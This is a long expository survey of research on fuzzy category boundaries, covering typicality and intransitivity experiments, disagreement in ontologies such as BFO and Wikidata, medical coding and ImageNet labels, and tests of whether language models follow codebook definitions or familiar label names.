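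Labov wrote a definition of "cup" that allows for this. Let *r* be the amount by which the ratio of width to depth differs from 1. Up to an inner limit *b*, people always say "cup". Beyond an outer limit *t* they never do, and in between the probability is

(*t* − *r*) / (*t* − *b*)

The inner limit is a sum with one term for each of the vessel's relevant features, such as a single handle or a use for hot drinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is 0.5 and *t* is 1.5. A vessel twice as wide as it is deep has an *r* of 1, so the probability that it is called a "cup" is 0.5. If a handle raises *b* to 0.9, the probability rises to about 0.83. A computer could store this definition as easily as one with a sharp boundary, although someone would have to measure how much each feature contributes.

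In 1983 Barsalou studied categories that people make up for a goal, such as "things to take from one's home during a fire". These also have typical and less typical members, even though people don't learn them as part of their language. Their best members are often close to an ideal rather than an average. For example, the best food to eat on a diet has as few calories as possible. Typicality in familiar categories also changes with point of view. Barsalou and Daniel Sewell found that American students rated robins and eagles as typical birds when judging as an average American would, but favoured swans and peacocks when trying to judge as an average Chinese person would. The second result is evidence about the students' stereotypes of China, not about Chinese usage.

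To test whether a stated purpose sharpens a category, Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) gave people either a practical or a technical, quasi-legal reason to classify borderline items. The technical reason made their answers no more all-or-none than the practical one. Only one condition, which implied a particular situation as well as a purpose, changed the answers significantly. Codebook writers should probably not expect annotators to agree more just because the introduction explains what the labels are for.

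### Car seats, chess and tall men

Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, tested whether people treat subclass relations as transitive, as an ontology does. In separate parts of a booklet, twenty students judged whether a car seat is a chair, whether chairs are furniture and whether a car seat is furniture. Ten of them said yes to the first two and no to the last. In a second experiment, 14 of the 15 students who called clocks furniture said that Big Ben was a clock but not furniture. Students accepted the first two relations and rejected the third in about 22% of the relevant sets of answers in the first experiment and 21% in the second.

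Hampton picked objects that he expected to produce the pattern, so the percentages do not measure how common it is. The pattern was rare when the general category was "tools" but made up 44% of the sets for knives as kitchen utensils.

Hampton tested whether people gave the intransitive pattern because they used a word in two senses. Calling a rocky ledge a shelf may be a metaphor, for example, which would explain why the ledge isn't furniture. If so, he argued, students who did not give the pattern should refuse to call the object a shelf at all. For 44 objects that had divided the students, 230 of the answers outside the pattern rejected the object from both categories, as this explanation predicts, but 232 accepted it in both. A second sense could therefore explain only about half the objects. Hampton instead proposed that people hear "chairs are furniture" as "chairs are typically furniture",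 which is how a description logic with a typicality operator would state it. The students still accepted the statement after rating the counterexamples. The anthropologist Robert Randall found similar cases in folk classifications of plants, such as a scrub oak that counts as an oak but not as a tree, although an oak is a kind of tree.

Adding the word "all" to a statement does not reliably make people interpret it as a logician would. Hampton (2012), in *Thinking intuitively*, describes an experiment in which people compared "All lambs are friendly" with "All dirty German lambs are friendly". The second must be true if the first is, so it cannot be less likely. Yet 46% of people thought the first was more likely, and 4% thought the second was. A designer surveying the public to check a subclass statement would do better to ask about awkward individual cases than about "all chairs".

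People also combine categories in ways that break the rule that a member of the combination must belong to both parts. In Hampton's 1988 experiment, participants typically denied that chess was a sport but accepted it as "a sport which is a game". Forgetting could explain some of these answers, since people judged the parts and the combination on different days. Chater, Lyon and Myers (1990), in *Why Are Conjunctive Categories Overextended?*, therefore added a control group that judged the single categories twice, then used strict logic to combine that group's second set of answers. People who judged the combination themselves accepted something they had excluded from one of the parts in 12.0% of responses, and rejected something they had accepted in both parts in only 3.1%. In the control group, these two kinds of error were about equally common, at 5.4% and 4.2%.

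The groups were small, with sixteen students in all, but the effect persisted in another experiment in which people could answer "just a game". Chater and colleagues suggest that people become more lenient as the number of criteria grows, just as house hunters with a long list of requirements will settle for a house that meets most of them. Consistent with this, people accepted even more items when three categories were combined. Only 3% of responses showed the pattern that Osherson and Smith described for the guppy, so that example is a weaker guide to everyday judgment than its fame suggests.

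People also answer inconsistently when categories are joined by "or". Many more people called a mushroom "a fruit or a vegetable" than called it a vegetable, though nobody called it a fruit. When Sam Alxatib and Jeff Pelletier showed people a picture of men of various heights, 45% agreed that one of the men was both tall and not tall. Given that result, it seems less absurd that the minimum rule of fuzzy logic makes a bicycle "a vehicle and not a vehicle" to degree 0.3. But Hampton points out that the rule still doesn't fit individual answers. Of 16 people who rejected both "he is tall" and "he is not tall", 11 accepted the two together, although the rule would give the combination a low score because both parts have low scores.

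### How much people differ

Early experimenters mostly averaged over their participants. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead tried to find out how many versions of a concept exist. They recruited 1,799 Americans online and asked each person 36 questions about a single animal or politician, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Every question appeared twice, and participants repeated their first answer 88% of the time.

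Marti and colleagues report an average reliability between people of 50%, which they interpret as meaning that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with their figures for individual words, which are as low as 33%. When a question has only two answers, pairs drawn from a large group must agree about half the time even if the group splits evenly. The 50% therefore cannot be ordinary percentage agreement, and it is not directly comparable with the 88%.

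Their main analysis avoids this problem by sorting people into groups with similar answers, while allowing for individuals sometimes being inconsistent. With about a hundred people per word, the analysis found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two people fell into the same group ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?", gave similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

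These experiments measured what people associate with a word, but people can differ in these associations and still apply the word to the same things. For example, two people may disagree about whether seals are graceful but agree on which animals are seals. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without sharing the same concepts. The variation may not matter for a database that only has to record which animals are seals. It matters more for one that records which animals are graceful, or for a system that tries to infer what users think of seals.

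Marti and colleagues also asked people to guess how many others out of a hundred would give the same answer. For most questions the guesses were about two-thirds, even when hardly anyone agreed. An ontology author who relies on their own sense of what everyone means by a word is likely to overestimate agreement in the same way.

People can disagree because a case is borderline or because they have different ideas of the category. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*. First, 253 people adjusted the features of cartoon faces to make them as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Then 684 others rated the faces for six emotions. When the ratings were combined into positive and negative feeling, people disagreed most about the ambiguous faces, as expected for borderline cases. But when rating happiness alone, they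 disagreed more about the happy faces than the ambiguous ones, which suggests that clear cases can produce disagreement too. However, these were ratings of degree, and people who disagree about how happy a clearly happy face looks may still all call it happy.

### Languages and expertise

Malt and colleagues (1999) asked speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese to name 60 ordinary containers and to sort them by similarity. English speakers mostly divided them among "jar" (19), "bottle" (16) and "container" (15), while Chinese speakers gave 40 of them one name. The three groups agreed much more in how they sorted the objects than in how they named them. People can evidently see the same similarities and still divide objects among words differently. Labels translated from English into Chinese could therefore cover different sets of objects even if the translator chose the best available word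 each time.

*Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* (2026) found more agreement between languages, but it compared ratings of concepts rather than category boundaries. In the study, 253 speakers of eight languages rated 207 basic concepts on 13 dimensions. A component common to all participants explained about 66% of the variation in the ratings, and language-specific effects about 4%. The concepts came from the Swadesh list, which linguists compiled from meanings they expected most languages to have a word for, so the list favours agreement. Languages can also share broad associations while drawing category boundaries differently, as with the containers.

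Expertise also changes categories, and different kinds of expertise change them differently. In 1997, Douglas Medin and colleagues asked taxonomists, park maintenance workers and landscapers to sort kinds of tree. The taxonomists and maintenance workers sorted by physical features but weighted them differently. The landscapers grouped trees by their uses, but did not rely on those groups when they reasoned about which trees would share a property. In another case, cited by Marti and colleagues, philosophers viewed "knowledge" differently from other people. An organization that wants a category to match "expert usage" therefore has to specify which kind of expert it means.

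### Human judgments as a target for machines

Researchers have since used the ratings of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg to test language models. The better target for a model that decides what belongs in a category is the share of people who accept each item, preferably along with how often they change their minds. A model that labels bookends as furniture with complete confidence may agree with many people, but it doesn't reflect people's uncertainty. Typicality ratings suit a system that has to pick a good example, such as a picture for a dictionary entry. Combined categories need their own judgments, because an answer computed from the parts would exclude chess.

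A test with many easy items, such as whether a cucumber is furniture, will raise almost any model's score, so borderline items should be scored separately. Hampton's predictions from typicality correlated with people's decisions at about 0.93 across all 482 items, but at 0.85 once he removed the items that nearly everyone accepted or rejected.

The choice of participants matters just as much. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, criticizes studies of this type for assuming that the average answers of young adults hold for everyone and for treating individual differences as a nuisance. Rosch's norms describe American students of the 1970s, so they may be a poor standard for a system that Japanese pensioners will use.

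Word lists also leave out the particular object and the reason for classifying it. A student who ticks a box for "golf cart" has no golf cart to look at, and the answer has no consequences. Someone who codes accident reports works from a manual and a description of one vehicle on one road, and must produce figures that other states can use. Hampton had to invent specific objects, such as a torch on a miner's helmet, because no norms existed at that level of detail. His students' answers about those objects often differed from what their general statements implied. A model's output may match people's judgment that chairs are furniture but not their judgment about car seats.

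## Audits of ontologies and labelled datasets

Someone who builds a database has to assign each thing to one of the available classes, and other people have to be able to find it there. Auditors check how well this works by asking several people to classify the same things or by searching a finished database for contradictions. Some of the problems they find come from carelessness, and a second look would correct them. Others come from definitions that people can't apply or from real disagreement about the things themselves, which more care wouldn't resolve.

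### Experts and the Basic Formal Ontology

The Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) is an upper ontology, with general classes such as process, object and role. Biomedical ontologists place their own classes under these so that other teams can combine the results. This works only if different teams choose the same general class for the same thing. Stevens, Lord and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying Domain Entities under Upper Ontology Classes*, tested whether experts do this. Eight of the 16 BFO contributors they invited completed a survey about 46 things related to travel. Each item came with a sentence of context, such as "I like drinking a beer with my pizza". The experts picked a class for each item from a list and could consult the ontology as they worked.

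On average, 51% of the experts chose the class that Stevens and colleagues had chosen. Kappa among the experts themselves was 0.52.

| Item | Authors' class | Most common expert answer | Experts who gave it (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist | role | role | 8 |
| Bus | object | object | 7 |
| Clubbing | process aggregate | process | 7 |
| Vacation location | spatial region | site | 6 |
| To wash | function | process | 5 |
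| Take-off time | temporal interval | temporal instant | 4 |
| Tan line | one-dimensional region | object boundary | 3 |

The 51% is a poor measure of how much the experts disagreed with one another, because on some items they agreed with one another but not with Stevens and colleagues, who accept that they may have misclassified some items. If the most popular answer counts as correct, the experts were right 69% of the time. Kappa doesn't depend on the authors' own answers, so it is better evidence that experts are inconsistent.

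All eight experts matched the authors on some items, putting tourists and bus drivers under role and a tour party under object aggregate. They did worst on regions of space and of space-time, which accounted for seven of the nine items that no expert classified as the authors did. They did only moderately better on classes that are used more often. Function, for example, appears in about 20% of the ontologies in a large biomedical repository, yet only three experts chose it for "to wash", the only item meant to test it.

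The survey introduced clubbing with the sentence "We went clubbing every night, because I like many people dancing together." Stevens and colleagues chose process aggregate, a collection of processes, because each dancer is doing something separate and the dancers don't interact. Seven of the eight experts chose process, perhaps because the dancers are in one place and moving to one piece of music, and the eighth chose object aggregate. One of the seven commented, "Maybe a process aggregate?" The words "every night" add another ambiguity, since the sentence could also be about a series of evenings. The disagreement came from the lack of a rule for when several activities count as one, rather than from carelessness or ignorance about nightclubs.

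Stevens and colleagues classed "vacation location" as a spatial region, while six experts classed it as a site, the class that also covers a bay or a hotel room. One expert explained that BFO's spatial regions are parts of a fixed, Newtonian space. On that reading, Paris passes through different regions as the Earth moves, so a region cannot be where someone goes on holiday. The argument is good, but few ontology builders would think of it. Stevens and colleagues reply that BFO never states its frame of reference, so they regard such cases as hard to resolve.

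The experts tended to be less confident about the items they disagreed on, which suggests that they often knew when a case was hard. Take-off time was one exception. Their average confidence about it was 4.5 out of 5, but only half of them chose the same answer.

Each expert answered only once, so the survey cannot separate firm disagreement from wavering, as McCloskey and Glucksberg could by holding a second session. The items also came in a fixed order, with many of the hardest near the end, when people may have been tired. In real work, an ontologist could ask a colleague what "clubbing" meant. On the other hand, the participants knew BFO far better than most people who have to use it.

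A team that always uses "site" where another team would use "spatial region" may never notice the difference, because searches of its own ontology still work. But when someone combines the two ontologies, a search may miss half the relevant entries, and if the two classes exclude each other, the combined ontology is inconsistent.

### "Instance of" and "subclass of" in Wikidata

Wikidata, a free database that anyone can edit, provides a much larger test than the one with eight experts and 46 items. It had more than 118 million items in September 2025, according to Patel-Schneider and Doğan's *Wikidata as a Challenge for Rule Systems*.

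Its ontology is based on two relations. "Instance of" links a thing to a class, so Earth is an instance of terrestrial planet. "Subclass of" links a class to a broader class, so terrestrial planet is a subclass of planet. As in other ontologies, a member of a class also belongs to any broader class, so Earth is also a planet.

English uses "is a" both for members of a kind ("Earth is a planet") and for its subtypes ("a terrestrial planet is a planet"). Speakers also switch between kinds and individuals without noticing. In *Type or Individual?*, Dadalto, Almeida and colleagues give the example "they drive the same car", which could mean one vehicle or one model.

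Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata*, compared 311 weekly copies of the database from October 2014 to January 2021. Editors had removed or replaced about 935,000 "subclass of" statements, changing 444,000 of them to "instance of". They made the opposite change 44,000 times. Chemical Markup Language, for example, went from a subclass of markup language to an instance of one, while laboratory centrifuge went from an instance of laboratory equipment to a subclass. Both changes look right, since there is one Chemical Markup Language and many centrifuges. Shenoy and colleagues assume that later edits are generally better than earlier ones, which is reasonable, but counting edits can't show how many introduced new mistakes.

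Wikidata listed French as both an instance and a subclass of language. This is a harder case because French is one language among many, but it also has varieties, such as Quebec French and Swiss French, each of which someone might count as a language. Dadalto and colleagues suggest two entries, one for the particular language and one for the class of its varieties. That would resolve the logical problem, but an ordinary speaker who says that French is a language has not chosen between the two and has no reason to.

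Dadalto and colleagues found 2,035,434 pairs in Wikidata in which an item was both an instance and a subclass of the same class. An earlier team had counted 15,177 in 2016, according to Patel-Schneider and Doğan (2024), in *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes*. A few bad decisions repeated by software can produce most of such a total. Gene and protein account for about 85% of the pairs, and many of these came from bulk imports, in which people and bots copied records from biological databases without settling whether each record stood for a class or an individual.

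Wikidata recorded Frank Hilker as an instance of mayor, mayor as a subclass of public office, and public office as a subclass of position, which implies that Frank Hilker is a position. Dadalto and colleagues think mayor should be an instance of position, not a subclass, because the members of "position" are jobs and not the people who hold them.

### One error about genes

Two classes are disjoint if nothing can belong to both. Wikidata's editors can declare classes disjoint, and a program can then search for anything that breaks the rule. In *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024) checked all 7,027 pairs declared disjoint as of August 2024. They found 86,042 violations by classes and 9,951,333 by instances. These are sums over all the pairs, so the same item can count more than once.

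When a class breaks a rule, everything beneath it inherits the problem. Doğan and Patel-Schneider therefore looked for the most general class in each group of violations, which they call the culprit. They found 14,480 culprits, of which 10,753 were related to genes.

The word "gene" can mean a physical piece of a molecule in a cell, or the sequence of bases in that molecule, which a laboratory can store as data. Wikidata had one entry for both. It placed gene under abstract entity, which suits the sequence, but placed thousands of more specific kinds of gene under concrete object, which suits the molecule. The two classes are disjoint, so strictly these kinds of gene could have no members, like the wheelchairs in the airline's ontology.

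The audit did not flag the entry for gene itself, because it fell under only one of the two headings. An auditor who corrected the flagged classes one at a time would have made more than ten thousand edits without fixing the cause. Doğan and Patel-Schneider proposed removing the link between gene and abstract entity, since genes are physical. They had not yet made the change when they published, because it would have interfered with the rest of their investigation.

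They had already made the opposite choice for a similar entry, "biological sequence", keeping the abstract reading and cutting the physical one because another ontology classed the same concept as data. Either choice is defensible. When statements contradict each other, at least one must be removed, but someone has to decide which.

Other violations in the audit had different causes. "Linguistic rights activist" was a subclass of "social movement", which is plainly a mistake because an activist is a person. "Food waste" was under two incompatible headings because the label can mean wasted food or the act of wasting it. Artificial lakes caused a violation because Wikidata classed all lakes as natural objects. As with chairs and furniture, the statement is true of typical lakes but not of all lakes.

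Sometimes the rule itself was wrong, as when Wikidata's editors declared land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft disjoint, even though a seaplane is both a watercraft and an aircraft. In *A Multi-Axial Mindset for Ontology Design*, Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2025) list the same division as one that allows overlap, alongside a separate division into manned and unmanned vehicles. They argue that a database can hold several such divisions at once, whereas BFO makes one basic split and sorts everything within it.

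Editors can record real disagreement about the world fairly easily, provided that they recognise it. Wikidata's entry for Earth gives an origin about 4.5 billion years ago and records that Young Earth creationists dispute this. Both sides know what "Earth" refers to, so splitting the entry or rewriting a definition would not help.

### The state of repair

Repairs began in July 2024. Patel-Schneider and Doğan found 120 items that counted as instances of themselves, including several people, and corrected the 113 that were mistakes. They also found "Bennifer", the nickname for a celebrity couple, recorded as an instance of Jennifer Lopez. It was one of 591 items that were instances of individual people. A single wrong statement about an entry called Ogham Person Concept caused 538 of these errors.

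The repairs had mixed effects. Most classes should contain individuals, and a few should contain other classes, but long chains of classes within classes usually indicate an error. The number of classes at the top of a chain of at least six levels fell from 1,413 to 722. But the number of classes that Wikidata placed at both the second and the third level, where no class with members can be, rose from 3,159 to 3,446. Other people kept editing during those weeks, so the repairs did not necessarily cause the rise, but they clearly had not fixed the main source of the problem. Patel-Schneider and Doğan found more conflicts in biochemistry.

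In September 2025, the same two auditors reported that Wikidata still had no mechanism for inferring what follows from its statements, and repeated the violation counts from 2024. A month later, Patel-Schneider (2025), in *A Call to Improve the Wikidata Ontology*, complained that the community had paid less attention to fixing such problems than to adding classes.

Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, report the most alarming figures, but they tested items against a very strict pattern for using "instance of" and "subclass of". In most of the six fields they studied, at least 40% of randomly sampled items broke the pattern, and in fields such as genetics and geography, between 80% and nearly 100% did. Under this pattern, a class should not be an instance of any other substantive class. That would apparently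 rule out an arrangement that Dadalto and colleagues present as correct, in which terrestrial planet is a subclass of astronomical object and an instance of astronomical object type. Zhao and Takeda themselves say that it would be wrong to treat every such item as a mistake, since some things really do have several aspects.

Many Wikidata properties have a type constraint, a rule about what kinds of thing may have the property. Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald (2026), in *WiCleanData*, report about six million violations of these constraints in May 2026, and say that many of the flagged facts are true. For example, Wikidata lists *The Mask* as a notable work of Max, an animal, but flags this because the rule for notable works doesn't allow his class, "individual animal". The total can't be compared with the ten million disjointness violations of 2024, because the rules are different, so it doesn't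 show that Wikidata has improved.

An editor can remove a violation by changing either the fact or the rule. Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations* that changing the rule can clear many violations at once. Shenoy and colleagues had found a good candidate for a rule change in the property "towards", which was supposed to apply to transport stops. All 64 uses broke the rule, including 28 about veins, where editors had naturally extended the word to describe the direction of blood flow.

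Peng and colleagues built a cleaned copy of Wikidata. They showed three language models the labels and descriptions of each pair of linked classes, asked whether one was a subclass of the other, and took the majority answer. They then simplified the type constraints and removed the facts that still violated them. The copy has about 35,000 classes instead of 4.2 million and keeps about 93% of the facts they started with. It contains no type violations by design, so their absence doesn't show that the remaining classes match how people use the words. The models also judged each link separately. They correctly accepted book as a subclass of communications media, but further links lead from there to "state", which wrongly makes a book a kind of state. People don't always accept the conclusion of such a chain either, as Hampton found with car seats.

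### Agreement between medical coders

Wikidata's contributors are mostly volunteers with no common training, whereas clinical coders are often professionals and work with much more detailed instructions. Two of the coders' main systems are SNOMED CT, a terminology with hundreds of thousands of clinical concepts arranged in a formal hierarchy, and the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for statistics and often for billing.

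Chiang, Hwang and colleagues (2006), in *Reliability of SNOMED-CT Coding by Three Physicians Using Two Terminology Browsers*, asked three physicians to code 242 concepts from published eye cases. The physicians' codes matched exactly for 44% of the concepts when they searched with one program and 53% with the other. A single physician who switched programs could choose a different code for as many as 55% of the concepts. That physician's view of the disease presumably had not changed, so much of the variation must have come from searching a huge list with many near-equivalents. Exact matching is also a harsh test, because it counts a slightly broader code as just as wrong as a code for a different disease.

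Andrews, Richesson and Krischer (2007), in *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts among Coding Experts*, sent 319 questions and answers from research forms to three commercial coding companies. Even under a liberal definition of agreement, the companies agreed little about what the items meant, so professional experience was evidently not enough to ensure consistent coding. Research forms may be unusually hard to code, however, because a question such as whether a symptom has ever occurred combines a symptom, a time and a person's answer, and coders can reasonably differ about which part to code.

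Studies of the ICD have mostly compared hospitals' codes with a second reading of the patient's records. An early example, *Accuracy of Diagnostic Coding for Medicare Patients under the Prospective-Payment System* (Hsia, Krushat and colleagues, 1988), rechecked 7,050 American records. Errors had put 20.8% of the patients in the wrong payment group, and 61.7% of these errors favoured the hospital. Random errors should favour the hospital about half the time, so the imbalance suggests that money influenced some of the coding. A simple agreement score would not have shown this.

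In *Assessing Validity of ICD-9-CM and ICD-10 Administrative Data*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2008) studied 4,008 Canadian hospital charts that coders had classified under both systems. For each of 32 conditions, they measured how often the codes recorded the condition when reviewers had found it in the chart. The rate ranged from about 9% to 83% under ICD-9-CM and from about 13% to 81% under ICD-10, so the new categories made little difference overall. Coders may leave out a condition because it had little to do with the hospital stay, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean they misunderstood the category.

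These figures are out of date, since both the terminologies and the software have changed. But they show that agreement between human medical coders can be low, which makes a single coder's choices an unreliable standard for judging a program.

### Image labels from WordNet

Image datasets need more labels than a team of experts could supply. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took the classes for *ImageNet* from the nouns in WordNet. They used search engines to collect candidate pictures for each class, then gave online workers a definition of the class and asked which pictures contained an example of it. The version that became a standard test for image recognition has 1,000 classes and gives each picture one label.

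The workers answered a yes-or-no question about one class and did not have to say whether another class would fit as well or better. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) found in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that more than a fifth of the images contain objects from several classes. A picture of a desk may also show a monitor and a keyboard, but the official label names only one of them. A model that answers "monitor" can therefore be marked wrong even though the picture shows one.

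In *Are We Done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for the 50,000 test images and allowed more than one per image. The original label was among the acceptable ones about 90% of the time. Some recent models did slightly better, so their predictions matched people's judgments more closely than the original labels did.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used models to flag suspicious labels and asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. This method will tend to miss errors that models have learned to repeat, because those labels match the models' predictions.

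Some mistakes require an expert to spot. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, had ecologists examine 13,450 test images of wild animals and found that 12% had the wrong label, with more than 90% wrong in some classes. The ecologists also found classes that overlapped or had no clear definition. A majority vote among online workers would not correct mistakes the workers make because they cannot tell two similar species apart.

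In other cases, the label looks right only to someone who hasn't read the definition. ImageNet has one class for "sunglasses" and another for "sunglass". WordNet defines a sunglass as a convex lens that focuses the sun's rays and can start a fire, but the pictures in that class mostly show ordinary sunglasses. The search engines and the workers seem to have used the word's more familiar meaning. A model trained on the two classes has to separate pictures that people could not tell apart.

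In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed by hand every answer marked wrong for some leading models on a multi-label version of ImageNet. They judged nearly half of these answers to be correct. At that level of accuracy, a model's score depended heavily on how generously the reviewers interpreted the class names.

WordNet also supplied ImageNet with classes of people. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, examined all 2,832 of these and judged 1,593 to be unsafe because the labels were offensive or sensitive. They then asked people how easily a picture could show each of the remaining 1,239, and only 158 passed. WordNet includes a word because English speakers use it, and many words for people describe something a photograph can't show. A photograph of a philanthropist, for example, usually doesn't show that the person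 gives money away. An annotator who accepts the label is guessing from clothes and surroundings, and a model trained on the result will learn those guesses.

The ImageNet team decided to remove the unsafe classes, but for ordinary classes with debatable members, another option is to keep everyone's answers. For *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected about 511,000 judgments of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, records how about 50 people classified each picture. If 30 say "cat" and 20 say "dog", a model can learn that split instead of the single label "cat". Models trained this way performed better on new and altered images than models trained on single labels.

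The split may arise because the pictures are only 32 pixels square and people can't make out the animal, even though they would agree if they saw it clearly. In that case they are unsure about the picture, whereas with bookends they were unsure about the category. CIFAR-10 also leaves out some borderline cases. It excludes pickup trucks from both "automobile" and "truck", so the 50 answers per picture cannot show which of those labels people would give a pickup.

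## Do language models follow a written definition or the familiar word?

Researchers use language models to label thousands of texts that would take human annotators months. They put a codebook and a text in the prompt, ask for the label that fits best, and check a sample of the answers against human labels. A high score is good evidence that the model will agree with the annotators on similar texts, but it does little to show that the model used the codebook.

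Suppose a codebook defines a protest as a public gathering that makes a political demand, and a news report describes a crowd demanding higher wages. A model that applies the definition will answer "protest", and so will a model that relies on the word's usual meaning. Their answers will differ only on cases where the definition differs from ordinary usage, and a sample may contain few of these.

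Those cases matter because projects define the same word differently. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give the example of the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States and includes rallies in support of a person or issue. In CAMEO, an older scheme for coding political events, the protest class excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. A model that always relies on the familiar meaning of "protest" will classify supportive rallies the same way under both schemes, so it must be wrong under one of them.

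### Separating the label from the definition

Halterman and Keith devised tests in which a model cannot find the right answer from the label alone. In one, they replaced the labels with neutral codes such as LABEL_1. In another, they shuffled the labels so that each one stood next to a different category's definition. A model that follows definitions should do as well on both tests as it does with the original labels. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, two small open models, did worse on both when they classified reports of political violence in Pakistan from the BFRS dataset.

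Mistral's individual mistakes also suggest that it follows the familiar word over the written definition. It labelled one article RALLY, apparently because the first sentence contained the word "rally", although the text fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. It also chose WELFARE_POSITIVE for a passage supporting education funding, even though the codebook excludes education from that label. Mistral's score rose when Halterman and Keith reduced an already shortened codebook to the labels alone.

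A lower score on shuffled labels still leaves open what the model did instead. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, therefore sorted every answer by what it matched. Their method is easiest to see with three protest categories and some invented definitions:

| Label | Original definition | Reassigned definition |
|---|---|---|
| MARCH | Protesters walk together along a route | Protesters gather in one place to hear speakers |
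| RALLY | Protesters gather in one place to hear speakers | Protesters occupy a building and refuse to leave |
| SIT-IN | Protesters occupy a building and refuse to leave | Protesters walk together along a route |

The model receives only the reassigned definitions, then a report that 200 teachers walked from the station to the town hall to demand smaller classes. Human coders, who worked from the original codebook, labelled this report MARCH. A model that follows the reassigned definitions should answer SIT-IN, because that label now has the definition about walking along a route. If it answers MARCH, it has kept the original label. RALLY fits neither set of definitions, and "WALKOUT" is invalid because the codebook has no such label.

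In their audit, Mishra and colleagues moved each definition, along with its clarifications and examples, to a different label. They made ten of these rearrangements and tested Mistral-7B on 1,000 documents from each of three datasets: CCC, BFRS and Manifesto. Manifesto consists of sentences from party manifestos, sorted by policy.

| Dataset | Matched the reassigned definition | Kept the original label | Matched neither | Invalid |
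|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC (8 labels) | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| BFRS (12 labels) | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Manifesto (49 labels) | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

Picking labels at random would match the reassigned definition about 12.5% of the time on CCC, 8% on BFRS and 2% on Manifesto. Mistral did barely better than that on BFRS and Manifesto, and slightly worse on CCC.

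The definitions evidently affected Mistral's answers without determining them. On BFRS and Manifesto, most of its answers matched neither the new definition nor the old label. When it was given only the label names, its F1 score on BFRS was about 0.45. If it had ignored the reassigned definitions, it should have kept the original label about that often, but it did so only 21% of the time.

Larger models have not clearly solved the problem. Llama-3.3-70B, which has about ten times as many parameters as Mistral, was given a smaller test with 200 documents per dataset. It matched the reassigned definition 24.5% of the time on both CCC and BFRS, and kept the original label 57% of the time on CCC and 45% on BFRS. On Manifesto, it never matched the reassigned definition. These figures are rough because the test used only one rearrangement, and Mistral's results varied considerably between rearrangements.

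### The effect of training and examples

Mishra and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, continuing each model's training on thousands of human-labeled texts. Scores under the original codebook improved for both models on all three datasets. But when the team repeated the audit, both models kept the original label 5 to 29 percentage points more often than before. Agreement with the reassigned definitions fell for both models on CCC and rose by 2 points for Llama on Manifesto. The other three changes were too small or uncertain to be called a rise or a fall.

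This is likely because the definition and the label never conflict in the training examples. A text about people walking along a route always comes with the label MARCH, so a model can learn which texts go with which label without learning to use the definition. Training rewards both approaches equally because they give the same answer.

Fine-tuning can still be worthwhile for anyone who wants more labels of the same kind. Halterman and Keith used it to raise Mistral's F1 on BFRS from 0.53 to 0.82. But if researchers later revise a definition, the fine-tuned model may keep applying the old one.

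Researchers can also raise accuracy by putting labelled examples in the prompt. Mishra and colleagues searched the training data for the texts most similar to each text they wanted to classify, and showed the model those texts with their labels. With 20 examples alongside the codebook, Mistral's F1 on BFRS rose from 0.55 to 0.77. However, a simple program that took the most common label among the same 20 examples achieved about nine-tenths of this gain without using a language model or any definitions.

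Next, the team reassigned the examples' labels without changing the texts. This cut Mistral's F1 on BFRS from 0.77 to 0.46, even with the original codebook in the prompt. In a separate test, the team gave every definition a new label but kept the old labels on the examples, and Mistral's F1 against the new codebook was only about 0.02. When the examples also had the new labels, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset. Mistral could have achieved most of this gain by copying the labels of similar examples, so the gain may not mean that it followed the new definitions.

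A model given a new definition with examples labeled under the old one will often apply the old category, so anyone who revises a codebook should also relabel its examples.

### Moving a boundary

Calling a march a sit-in is a strange instruction, and human coders might also make mistakes or assume that the codebook had a misprint. When Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, gave GPT-4 plainly wrong definitions of terms such as "contradiction", it declined to answer, which is arguably better than following the definitions or quietly ignoring them. Models can also follow definitions consistently. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3 chose whichever label was paired with the definition of "neutral" in all six possible arrangements.

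Real codebooks seldom swap category names. More often they change what a category includes, as CAMEO does by excluding supportive gatherings from "protest". Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't test such changes.

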